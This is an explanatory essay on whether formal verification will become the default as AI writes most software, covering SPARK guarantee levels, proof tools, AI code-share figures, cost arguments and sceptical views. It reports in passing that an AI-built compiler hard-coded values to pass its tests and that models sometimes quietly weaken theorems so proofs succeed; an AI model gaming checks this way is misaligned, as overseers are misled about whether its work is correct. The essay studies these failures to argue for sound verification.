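# Will formal verification become the default when AI writes most software?

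## Formal verification and the levels of guarantee it can give

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with a machine checking the proof. Unlike a test, which tries the program on some inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows, including those nobody thought of. The idea dates from the late 1960s, and for most of its history few people outside research have used it. As the computer scientist Kleppmann noted in *Prediction* (2025), industrial software engineers seldom use it even for medical devices and aircraft, because the proofs take specialist training and a lot of labour.

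AI systems now write much of the new code at some large companies. They have also become fairly good at writing proofs, which may be removing an old obstacle to verification. Whether verification becomes normal depends partly on what people mean by it. Engineers call a program "verified" when they have proved that it never accesses the wrong memory, and also when they have proved the much stronger claim that it always returns the right answer.

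### Specifications, proofs and the programs that check them

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must or must not do. Ordinary requirements are too loose to prove anything about. For example, "This function sorts a list" leaves open what the list contains and what counts as sorted. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, an essay by Wayne, a specialist in formal specification, gives a more precise version, in which a list *l* of integers is in ascending order when *l*[*i*] ≤ *l*[*j*] for every pair of positions *i* < *j*.

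Programmers write such statements in several ways. Users of Isabelle state a theorem about the program, separately from the code. In languages such as SPARK and Dafny, the programmer gives each function a contract, which consists of a precondition that restricts the inputs and a postcondition that constrains the result. Some languages have types expressive enough to include "sorted list", and the compiler rejects any function declared to return a sorted list unless the code establishes that the result is sorted.

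The proof shows that the program meets the specification. Insertion sort, for example, keeps a sorted stretch at the front of the list and inserts one more element into it on each pass. A stretch of one element is sorted. If the first *k* elements are in order, and the routine puts the next one after everything smaller and before everything larger, then the first *k* + 1 elements are in order. The whole list is therefore in order once *k* reaches its length. The statement "the first *k* elements are in order" is called a loop invariant, and much of the work in verification is finding invariants that are strong enough. A mathematician would accept this argument as it stands, but a machine-checked proof needs far more detail. Wayne's example is the rule that *a* + (*b* + *c*) equals (*a* + *b*) + *c*, which somebody has to prove or assume. The rule fails in C++ when one of the sums exceeds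 the largest integer the machine can hold.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes out the full proof, and a small proof checker, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. This division of labour suits language models. Kleppmann argues that it does no harm if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

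An automatic solver, such as Z3 from Microsoft Research, can make a written proof unnecessary. A verification tool first breaks the question of whether a program meets its contract into many small logical conditions, called proof obligations. Suppose a list has positions 1 to *n*, and a loop reads the element at position *i* + 1 while *i* < *n*. The obligation is to show, from 1 ≤ *i* and *i* < *n*, that *i* + 1 ≤ *n*. The solver searches for integers that satisfy the premises but violate the conclusion. There are none, so the read is safe for a list of any length. If the programmer had written *i* ≤ *n* instead, the solver would find the counterexample *i* = *n*, where the loop reads past the end of the list.

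Solvers cannot settle every proof obligation. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI coding agents wrote in SPARK, nearly all of it without human-written code. GNATprove, SPARK's verification tool, discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Solvers handled almost all of them, but could not prove a lemma about byte positions in an encryption scheme or an identity about rearranging an eight-by-eight block of bits. For these, an agent had to write proofs in Isabelle, whose kernel checked them step by step.

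Unlike formal verification, testing can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, lists of ten 32-bit integers alone. A few well-chosen lists will often expose most mistakes, but they can miss some. For example, merge sort repeatedly splits a list in half, and an obvious way to find the middle is to add the first and last positions and divide by two. With 32-bit integers, that sum can overflow once the list has more than about a billion elements, so tests on shorter lists won't reveal the bug. A solver can easily find positions that cause the overflow because it works on the formula and doesn't need to build the list.

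Tests have an advantage over proofs because they run the actual program on an actual machine. Donald Knuth once warned readers of a piece of code that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". A proof is about a mathematical description of the program, and it guarantees what it appears to guarantee only if its trusted base is sound, which includes the checker, the specification, the compiler, the hardware and the model of the environment.

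### How much code AI writes

The case for more verification starts from the claim that AI writes code faster than people can read it. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reports in *Cloud Next ‘26* that AI generated 75% of the company's new code as of April 2026, with engineers approving it. The share had been 50% the previous autumn and, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, 25% in October 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

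These are the companies' own figures about tools they sell, and they measure different things. Anthropic's May figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the remaining lines include auto-generated material that no human typed either. The company separates this figure from a looser estimate of "90% or more", which includes scripts and experimental code. The listing prospectus does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and in it Anthropic acknowledges that third parties have not verified several of its operating metrics. Part of the rise from 80% to 90% could therefore be due to a change in what was measured.

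That worry has a precedent. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive held for a minority of teams, and that the company-wide share of merged lines was more like 50%. Pichai has since dropped the measure. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he now considers it uninformative because AI is involved in nearly every line Google ships.

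Figures for the wider industry are lower and less certain. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) began as an AI agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the GitHub data in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). In a survey of 1,149 professionals by the code-quality company Sonar, respondents thought AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the survey result, describes the industry-wide share as unmeasured, which seems right. A few leading companies report that AI writes most of their software, but for the rest of the industry that claim is a plausible extrapolation from a steep trend.

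Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. That imbalance matters more here than the exact share of code that AI writes. If people cannot read all the code, it has to be checked some other way, and a proof is one candidate. What a proof can establish about the code depends on the level of guarantee.

### The SPARK levels

The most useful published scale of guarantees comes from SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada meant for safety-critical and security-critical software. In 2016 AdaCore, which develops SPARK's tools, and the defence and electronics group Thales tried SPARK on existing Ada projects and found that teams could adopt verification in stages (AdaCore, *New Guidance for Adoption of SPARK*, 2017). They named the stages Stone, Bronze, Silver, Gold and Platinum, each including the ones below it. *Climbing the Software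 Assurance Ladder*, by Dross, Foliard and colleagues, describes what each level guarantees and how the engineering firm Altran UK, a long-time SPARK user, chooses among them.

| Level | Guarantee | Source of the property | Typical use at Altran UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code keeps to the SPARK subset | Language rules | A step on the way, not a target |
| Bronze | No reads of unset variables; correct data flow | Language rules and declared data flow | Acceptable for the least critical software if other checks cover run-time errors |
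| Silver | No run-time errors | Language rules | The default, from the least to the most critical software |
| Gold | Selected key properties | Written by the developer | Worth strong consideration even at medium criticality |
| Platinum | Full functional correctness | Written by the developer | Rare, and then only for the most critical software |

The third column explains much of the difference in cost. Dividing by zero is an error in any program, so a tool can determine automatically what it needs to prove at Silver, though the programmer may still have to supply preconditions and invariants to complete the proof. At Gold and Platinum, someone also has to specify what the software is meant to achieve.

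SPARK has no separate level for memory safety, the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Three levels provide it together. The language subset required at Stone excludes unrestricted pointers, Bronze rules out reads of unset variables, and Silver rules out access beyond the end of an array. Many other languages provide memory safety without the rest of Silver's guarantees, and the sorting example below shows how much memory safety alone leaves out.

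Projects can also mix levels. Dross and colleagues report that developers of the SHOLIS system proved full functional correctness for the most critical parts and only the absence of run-time errors for less critical functions. The developers then used contracts about which data each part could access to show that the parts did not interfere with each other. Software described as verified may therefore have a small core at Platinum and everything else at Silver.

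### One sorting routine at every level

One example is a function that takes a list *A* of *n* integers and should return a list *B* with the same integers in ascending order. At each level, there is a property to prove about the function, and an incorrect version of the function that still has that property.

At the **Stone** level, the code obeys the rules of the SPARK subset. Suppose the routine swaps two elements through a temporary variable that the programmer forgot to initialize. The swap writes garbage into the list, but the code still passes because it is legal SPARK. Stone is in effect a strict coding standard, although bringing old code up to it can take substantial work. Thales engineers did not finish bringing a large, mature application into the subset in the five person-days they had allowed.

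At the **Bronze** level, the tool traces where each value comes from and rejects the swap, because the routine reads a variable that it never set. It does not yet check whether positions lie inside the list. A loop that compares each element with its right-hand neighbour therefore passes even if it goes one step too far and tries to read a neighbour of the last element, which does not exist.

When a C program uses a position outside a list, it may read or overwrite whatever lies beside the list in memory, which is how many security holes arise. In a memory-safe language, a run-time check detects the bad position and stops the program. A sorting routine that crashes on every list can therefore be memory-safe. It is useless, but an attacker cannot use the out-of-range access to read or corrupt neighbouring data.

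At the **Silver** level, the tool generates a proof obligation for every access, addition and division. The loop that runs too far fails with the counterexample *i* = *n*, and the overflowing midpoint in merge sort fails too. A routine that passes will not crash from an out-of-range position or an overflow on any list that its precondition allows. It may still not sort the list, because a function that returns *A* unchanged also has no run-time errors.

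Real software fails in the same way. One of the programs in Philipp's collection handles SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, and the agent that wrote it swapped two of the inputs from which both sides compute their encryption keys. GNATprove completed every proof, because the code could not crash and nobody had specified the correct input order as a property to prove. The opening exchange with an independent SSH program appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet was wrong.

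**Gold.** The developer now picks a property that matters. The obvious choice is that *B* is in ascending order:

*B*[*i*] ≤ *B*[*j*] for all positions *i* < *j*.

A routine that returns *A* unchanged no longer passes, but one that returns an empty list does, because an empty list contains no pair of elements in the wrong order. If the developer adds that *B* must have the same length as *A*, a list of *n* zeros passes. Requiring every element of *B* to occur in *A* excludes the zeros but admits a routine that returns the smallest element *n* times. Also requiring every element of *A* to occur in *B* is almost enough, but a routine that turns [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2] still passes. Its output is sorted, has the right length and contains the same values as the input, but has one 1 too few and one 2 too many.

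A correct sort has each of these properties, but a program could have all of them and still not sort correctly. Gold is useful when the chosen property is the one whose violation would cause harm. Dross and colleagues give the example that a lift must not move while its doors are open. A lift controller with that proof may still skip floors, but it will not move the lift while someone is in the doorway, provided the sensors and motors behave as the proof assumes.

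**Platinum.** The missing condition is that *B* is a permutation of *A*, meaning that each value occurs equally often in both:

count(*v*, *B*) = count(*v*, *A*) for every integer *v*.

If the routine changes the list only by swapping elements, this part is easy to prove, because a swap leaves every count unchanged. This condition and ascending order together determine the output, because a collection of integers has only one ascending arrangement. Any two routines that meet the specification therefore return the same answer on every input. Verification is most useful in cases like this, where someone can read a two-line specification instead of a routine that may be dozens of lines long.

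Sorting integers is an unusually favourable case, though. If a routine sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Smith may come out in either order. A program that relied on their original order would break if the routine swapped them, even though the proof would still be valid.

A sorting routine can also produce correct results and still be too slow to use. One that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one meets the specification, but twenty elements have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. A routine that loops forever never returns a wrong answer, so it satisfies any statement of the form "if the routine returns, the result is correct". Proving that a routine returns is a separate task, and full correctness in the everyday sense requires both proofs.

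**Beyond function.** Running time can also matter for secrecy. Insertion sort needs 999 comparisons on a list of a thousand elements that is already in order and 499,500 on the same list reversed, so someone who can time the routine learns something about the data without seeing it. This is a leak if the data are secret, as in cryptography. The remedy is constant-time execution, in which the steps a program takes and the memory addresses it uses do not depend on the secrets. A sorting routine can use the same schedule of compare-and-swap operations for every list of a given length.

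A functional specification cannot capture this, however complete it is, because it relates the output of one run to the input of that run. A sort that leaks secrets through its timing can satisfy it on every run. Constant time is a property of two runs considered together. If their inputs differ only in the secret part, an observer with a stopwatch must not be able to tell them apart. This can be stated and proved formally, but doing so requires a separate definition and a model of what the observer can measure. Philipp's project did not attempt such a proof. It checked several of its cryptographic modules with two tools that look for timing leaks, and Philipp classes the result as validated, not proven. The constant-time guarantee also does not build on the levels below it the way Platinum builds on Gold, since a routine that ignores its input and writes out *n* zeros runs in constant time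 even though it does not sort.

### What "by default" would have to mean

The lowest of these guarantees are already routine, and most programmers who rely on them would not call it verification. A type checker that accepts a function from lists of integers to lists of integers has established, before the program runs, something about all of its runs. Wayne treats this as partial verification built into the language, and counts Rust's memory safety as another case. Java, Python and JavaScript reach memory safety by a different route, managing memory on the programmer's behalf and checking accesses as the program runs. TypeScript, Python and JavaScript had the most contributors on GitHub in 2026, according to @IT, and all of them are memory-safe in ordinary use. (Older systems code in C and C++ is another matter.)

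Silver is uncommon, and Gold and Platinum are rarer still. An ordinary Python or Rust program can crash on an out-of-range list index, and its author usually hasn't proved that it won't.

Verification by default means that people expect ordinary new software to ship with machine-checked proofs of stated properties. The definition does not specify which properties, and the difficulty of the forecast depends almost entirely on that choice. If type checking is enough, the forecast came true long ago.

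If formal verification means reaching the Silver level, where code is proved free of run-time errors, the forecast is difficult but realistic. The language defines the properties to be proved, and solvers do most of the proving. Even before AI could help, teams at Thales with at most two days of formal training and some outside support reached this level for several pieces of software. In *New SPARK Adoption Guidance Published*, AdaCore recommends Silver for critical software, such as software subject to avionics or rail standards, and Bronze for as much of the remaining code as possible. The main reservation is that these results come from a language designed for proof. Wayne observes that most languages are built either for full verification or for none, and AI agents mostly write in the second kind.

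Gold would require somebody to decide, for each product, what must never go wrong. That list is often short. For a login system, it might contain only the requirement that nobody gets in with the wrong password. Wayne contrasts this with the full specification, which would also require a lockout after three failed attempts. Platinum is a much stronger claim for ordinary software because it requires a complete specification. Sorting has one because mathematicians settled what sorting is, but a web shop does not, and some of what its owners want cannot be stated formally at all. Philipp's agents built a working chat client, but people still had to judge whether its interface was smooth and looked acceptable.

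That project is also a fair indication of where AI-written, machine-checked software stood in mid-2026. The agents' code was proved functionally correct for standard hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange algorithm, all of which have mathematics simple enough to model. For every protocol implementation and post-quantum scheme in the collection, the proofs showed only the absence of run-time errors, except in some message-parsing code. So most of the AI-written code that could be cited as verified was at Silver.

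Kleppmann's forecast requires a stronger guarantee. He imagines people describing the properties they want, letting AI produce the code along with a proof, and no longer looking at the code, much as nobody reads the machine code a compiler emits. Silver is not enough for that, because a sorting routine that does nothing passes it. Gold is enough only if the chosen properties rule out every failure that users would mind. NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* let proof replace some human checking by waiving certain review items for some software, but only at Platinum.

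## The case that cheap proofs will make verification routine

People who expect verification to become routine argue mainly from cost. Kleppmann observes that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. Proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct, for instance, took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would reverse this cost difference and bring verification into the mainstream. He gave three reasons: proofs are about to become vastly cheaper, AI-written code needs a check that can replace human reading, and a proof checker catches the errors that language models make.

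### Kleppmann's three premises

The claim about cost is an extrapolation. A specialist still has to guide coding assistants through a proof, but Kleppmann expects the process to become fully automatic "in the next few years". Others reach the same conclusion by analogy with mathematics. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues point out in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) that AI's success rate on one set of formal theorems rose from 21% to over 82% within a few years. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded the verification start-up &Truth, told Metz of the New York Times that the methods behind AI's recent proofs of open conjectures can also verify software.

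Metz explains that the analogy is imperfect. Mathematics has had settled rules for centuries, whereas somebody has to write down how an application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it. Kleppmann accepts this and expects the difficulty to move to the specification. He counts that as progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof by hand. He is probably right, but once AI writes the proof, writing the specification could easily become the largest part of the remaining work.

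Kleppmann's point about human reading implies that if a proof can replace code review, it saves reviewers time even when the code has no bugs. The software engineer Congdon, responding to the prediction, agreed that the cost of reviewing and maintaining code is falling more slowly than the cost of writing it, but he would reserve full proofs for the components that the rest of a system depends on. He also worried that few people can read formal specifications, since a reviewer who doesn't understand the proof system can't find the gaps in a specification that AI wrote.

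The argument about proof checkers is the strongest of the three, since a model's failed attempts waste only computing time. Independently written checkers can guard against a fault in any one of them. But a checker only establishes that a proof supports its theorem. The verification researcher zoep (2026) warns in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. A checker will accept a proof of the weaker theorem, so somebody has to compare the theorem with the original request.

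### De Moura's case for rebuilding software with proofs

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and the solver Z3, argued in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) that AI also makes testing less trustworthy. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux, but de Moura says it hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and will not generalize. He concedes that property-based testing would probably catch this fault, but he claims that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit any fixed testing strategy, and that an attacker who has studied the tests can plant a bug that evades them.

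De Moura adds that a proof "cannot be gamed", because it covers every input. This is too strong, since the sorting routine that returns an empty list can be proved to produce output in ascending order. A proof does rule out a program that works only on the inputs somebody will try, which is how the compiler passed its tests, but it doesn't supply requirements missing from the specification.

He proposes reducing the work of writing specifications by using slow, obviously correct programs as the specifications. One example is a sorting routine that tries every possible ordering until it finds one that is sorted. An AI system could write a fast merge sort and prove that it returns the same list as the slow routine for every input, so people would have to read only the slow routine. The approach works best where a simple version exists, as it does for much of cryptography, compression and data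 storage.

De Moura predicts that engineers will rebuild the critical software stack in this way, layer by layer: cryptography, core libraries, databases such as SQLite, the code that reads network messages, and compilers. Each verified part would be open source, and anyone who built on it could rely on its proofs. He expects the benefits to grow with the size of the system, because two components that pass their own tests may still fail together. If each has a proof against a shared specification, their combination is correct too, at least for the properties the specification covers.

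His main evidence is an experiment in which a general-purpose model converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompression restores the original data. He concludes that the barrier to verified software is now the quality of the verification platform rather than AI capability. That conclusion fits poorly with his remark in the same essay that AI cannot yet prove the C compiler correct. It also makes further work on Lean, his own project, the most important next step.

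Some technical evidence supports it, though. The project's June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026), acknowledges that generating proof obligations inside proof assistants has not scaled so far. On a simple test program, Lean's default machinery took disproportionately longer as the program grew, a problem that better language models alone would not have fixed. Lean's developers wrote a new framework whose running time grew only in proportion to the program's length, up to the largest size shown. Without such work, they say, verifying something as large as the messaging app Signal would be too slow.

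### Vericoding

Bursuc and colleagues use the term "vericoding" for giving a model a formal specification and requiring it to produce both the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. Vibe coding starts instead from a description in ordinary language, and the person accepts whatever code the model writes.

One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification requires that if both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output does too, and that the output's value equals the sum of the inputs' values. It contains nothing about carrying. The model has to devise a method of addition and prove that it works for lists of any length. In the experiments, a program scanned each answer for known tricks, such as leaving a proof blank, and then ran the verification tool. If the answer failed, the model received the error messages and tried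 again, usually for up to five attempts in all. It could also change its code to make the proof easier.

Models available in 2025 succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the work to automatic solvers, while in Lean the model has to construct more of the proof. The task sets also differed, so the rates are not a clean comparison of the languages. Most tasks involved a single function. When the researchers inspected a sample of translated specifications, they found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. The results show that models can often write the code and proof once somebody has supplied a small, precise specification.

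The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, sees the method mainly as a way to keep control of AI, with fewer bugs as a secondary benefit. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed that people never deploy their most powerful neural networks, and instead use them to discover algorithms and export those algorithms as verified software. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger fraction of what they have learned. People would not need to understand the code or the proof, because a checker of about 300 lines of Python could validate the proof.

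He also predicted that the success rates would get much better "soon", and on small tasks they probably have. In May 2026 Logical Intelligence (2026), a start-up that sells AI for verification, announced a score of 100% on Verina, a collection that supplied some of the vericoding tasks. The company says Verina's creators confirmed the score.

### When verification pays

Kleppmann's economic observation can be written as a cost condition. The formula is this reference's own, not his. Verification pays the developer when

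*S* + *P* + *U* < *L* × *r* × *d*

where *S*, *P* and *U* are the costs of the specification, the proof and their upkeep as the software changes. *L* is the loss that the program's bugs would be expected to cause everyone if the developer relied on testing and review. The fraction *r* is the share of that loss that adding a proof would remove, and *d* is the share of the loss that falls on the developer.

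Suppose bugs in a program would cost $1 million over its lifetime, verification would prevent half of that loss, and the developer bears 30% of any losses. Verification is then worth $1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 = $150,000 to the developer. These numbers and the costs below are illustrative.

| | Proof by hand | Cheap proof, same upkeep | Cheap proof and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
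| Proof | $400,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Upkeep | $120,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Total cost | $560,000 | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| Losses saved for the developer | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Does it pay? | No | No | Yes |

In this example, making the proof twenty times cheaper isn't enough to make verification worthwhile, because even a free proof would leave $160,000 of other costs. Verification becomes worthwhile once upkeep gets cheaper too. The specification then makes up 44% of the total cost, up from 7% originally. The result also depends on how much of the losses the developer bears. At a total cost of $90,000, that share must be at least 18% for verification to pay.

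The optimists expect most of these terms to move in their favour. They agree that *P* will fall. Upkeep has been a problem because small edits can break proofs that rely on automatic solvers, which is one reason de Moura prefers proof assistants. Lean reports that proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library, adapt when engineers rewrite the code for new hardware, but gives no cost for this. Kleppmann also expects AI to help with specifications. *L* could rise because companies are shipping more code and AI makes attacks cheaper, and *r* could rise if people stop reading the code carefully, since ordinary review would then catch fewer bugs.

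The optimists have least to say about *d*. Kleppmann notes that users, not developers, bear the cost of bugs, but he doesn't predict that this will change. He suspects that culture will be the last obstacle, and so assumes that the condition will hold comfortably for most software. In VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*, Jason Gross of the start-up Theorem comes closer to explaining how *d* could change. He suggests that verification is now cheap enough that failing to use it for critical systems might count as gross negligence. If courts agreed, developers of those systems would bear more of the losses.

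The condition also leaves out two benefits that matter to the optimists' case. First, if a proof saved $50,000 of reviewers' time, verification would pay for itself in the middle column of the table, because the net cost would fall to $130,000. Second, De Moura thinks verified code generation could cut months of testing and qualification to hours for some products, and a company might pay for that speed even if its bugs cost little. Both benefits require managers, and sometimes regulators, to accept a proof in place of the checks they use now.

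### What investors are betting on

Investors have put substantial money into the idea. Axiom, founded in March 2025, raised $200 million a year later at a valuation of $1.6 billion, when it had about 20 employees, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). SVDaily's *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C* (2025) lists three rounds for Harmonic, of $75 million, $100 million and $120 million. Inc. Russia reports that &Truth has raised $70 million. These rounds total $565 million.

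This is evidence that investors think the market could be very large, but not that they think verification by default is likely. A one-in-ten chance of owning a company worth $16 billion has an expected value of $1.6 billion, so an investor can accept that valuation while thinking the company will probably fail. Investors' claims about the technology also vary. Matt Kraning of Menlo Ventures, which led Axiom's round, told one reporter that there were "early signs" that technology like Axiom's could help to find bugs. But in a joint statement that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, he and a colleague said that Axiom eliminates the risk of wrong outputs and of attack surfaces that nobody anticipated. A proof cannot in general rule out unanticipated attacks, because nobody will have specified a property that excludes an attack they did not think of.

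Some investors are also betting on mathematics. Axiom and Harmonic both began by building systems to solve mathematical problems. In November 2026, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Axiom announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Harmonic announced only in October 2026 that its model could verify chip designs and software written in C, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Chip designers already use formal verification, so Harmonic could do well in that market even if ordinary software stayed unverified.

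### Dates, stakes and forecasts that nobody can check

The forecasters rarely say when they expect any of this to happen, and none of the statements below comes with a probability.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleppmann | AI fully automates proof; verification goes mainstream | "Next few years"; "foreseeable future" | Asks readers for support on Patreon |
| De Moura | Engineers rebuild the critical software stack with proofs | None | Created Lean; co-founded the nonprofit that develops it; works at Amazon |
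| Tegmark | Vericoding gets much better; Signal becomes the first verified messaging app | "Soon" for vericoding; none for Signal | Co-founded the Beneficial AI Foundation, which runs the Signal project |
| Barrett | The methods that prove theorems can verify software | None | Co-chief executive of &Truth |
| Carina Hong | Code verification is "probably the next frontier" | None | Chief executive of Axiom |
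| Eve Bodnia | Critical infrastructure, chip design and finance will require verified code generation | None | Chief executive of Logical Intelligence |

Tegmark's role at the foundation comes from Ground News' *BAIF Launches 'Signal Shot' to Verify Signal Protocol Using AI*.

These people know the subject well, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if they were independent. De Moura and Barrett sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a computer-science library for Lean, with two Google DeepMind researchers, Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri. Zoep and Lean both cite an AI-assisted proof by Ilya Sergey as evidence of progress, and Sergey is now chief scientist at &Truth. Kleppmann appears to have the least to gain financially.

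His forecast of full automation in the next few years is also the easiest to check. It will have been wrong if specialists still have to guide AI through proofs about ordinary programs in 2030. The forecast that verification will become "mainstream" in the "foreseeable future" is too vague to test. De Moura says the only question is when the stack will be rebuilt, so no delay could prove him wrong. The one year he mentions, 2030, comes from a Microsoft executive's prediction that AI will generate 95% of code by then, which doesn't cover how much of that code anyone will verify.

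Tegmark's forecast is at least about a specific product, Signal. In November 2026 DeepMind announced that it had verified the core cryptographic code of Signal's protocol in four weeks (ETV Bharat, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). That code is much less than the whole app, and Chaudhuri, who worked on the project, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software (The Indian Express, *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*). A testable forecast that verification will become the default would need to specify a share of software, a level of guarantee and a year. An example is that by 2032 half of the new packages in a major public repository will ship with proofs that they have no run-time errors.

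## The case that most software will stay unverified

The sceptics make two claims. One is that verification can't work for most software, because nobody can state precisely what the software should do or model the world it runs in. The other is that it could work but developers won't pay for it, because the bugs it would prevent don't cost them enough. An answer to one claim may not answer the other. A way of writing specifications for web browsers, for instance, would not make anybody pay for a verified browser. AI is reducing *P*, the cost of proof, faster than the other terms in the cost condition, *S* + *P* + *U* < *L* × *r* × *d*, but most of the sceptics' arguments concern those other terms.

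### Systems that nobody can specify

The fullest case that verification can't work is *Specifications Don't Exist*, a July 2025 essay by Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the research consultancy Galois. Dodds separates tasks that are difficult from tasks that are merely expensive. He thinks people could verify GCC, a widely used compiler, with enough money, because researchers have already verified a smaller compiler. But he thinks no amount of money would be enough to verify a web browser, because nobody can formally define what a web browser is.

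According to Dodds, the most useful specifications are mathematically simple and easy to reason about, and they describe a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (small operating-system cores) have such specifications, and they are also the well-known successes of formal verification. Dodds considers them a tiny and unrepresentative niche. If he is right, we can infer little from the proof of the seL4 microkernel about the prospects for verifying a web shop.

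Other systems often have too many specifications. Some of Dodds's clients described a giant system in two slides, and others had a 7,000-page requirements document. There were also tests, user stories and things the team simply knew, and none of these matched each other. When Galois found that a system differed from its documents, the client might reply that the difference didn't matter, or that the team had changed that part six months ago.

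PDF proved hard to specify formally, even though it has a well-maintained public standard and many implementations. When a file won't open, people blame the program that reads it, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, each slightly differently. Galois spent several years formalizing the format for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The team could not classify most of the documents in a large collection as good or bad. The finished specification described neither what existing readers do nor what people agree readers should do.

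This objection concerns *S*, the effort of writing the specification, so making proofs easier does not answer it. Dodds expects that if proofs become abundant, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." According to an article in The Indian Express, Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, likewise said that people can't always specify what it means for code to be correct.

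Kleppmann thinks AI could help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and that the risk of losing subtleties is manageable. This assumes people have already settled what the software should do. De Moura's idea of using a slow, simple program as the specification has the same problem with PDF. The slow program would have to repair each faulty file in one particular way, and a proof would show only that the fast program repairs it the same way.

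A better reply is that people can organize the work of reaching agreement. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, calls specification the Achilles' heel of verification, but estimates that a coordinated effort of 100 to 120 person-years could produce 8 to 10 shared specifications for the world's core software. That is 10 to 15 person-years each, less than the seL4 proof took. The article also describes a tool from the research institute SRI that turns standards documents, including the PDF standard, into formal models and shows how a proposed change would affect an implementation. The proposal is plausible for the components it names, such as processor instruction sets, kernels, cryptographic libraries and databases, but many of these belong to the niche that Dodds already concedes.

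His argument is also much weaker against partial guarantees. Dodds himself counts Rust's guarantee of no memory errors as a simple formal specification. Wayne points out that even developers who don't know what their customers want can assume those customers don't want crashes or security holes. A team could therefore prove a browser free of run-time errors without agreeing on everything a browser should do. The argument rules out Platinum for most software and makes Gold harder, but it hardly affects Silver.

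### The gap between a proof and the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python that he says about a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes the properties people want, the specification meant to ensure them, the implementation, and reality. A proof shows only that the implementation meets the specification.

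Hatfield-Dodds criticizes proposals in AI safety, and he makes no claim that ordinary software will stay unverified. One proposal is to give a verifier a model of the world and a definition of safety, and have it prove that an AI system is safe. He objects that somebody would still have to show that the model matches the world. For example, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggest that machines for synthesizing DNA should require a proof that their output is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

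He also argues that verification tools can't usefully handle the weights of a neural network, the numbers it learns in training, because even a small model has a few billion of them, which is far too many. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof but make its conclusions irrelevant. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, written by someone who works on such methods, agrees that proving things about learned components is a "nonstarter". In one attempt on toy networks, the work needed for a proof grew almost as the cube of the network's width, so at that rate a network ten times as wide would take nearly a thousand times as much work to verify.

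In the cost condition, differences between the formal model and the real world lower *r*, the share of losses that a proof would remove. Making proofs cheaper can't raise *r*, because a proof can be valid and still miss bugs caused by wrong assumptions. For neural networks, the cost of proof, *P*, is also prohibitive, and even a free proof would need a specification of what counts as a good answer.

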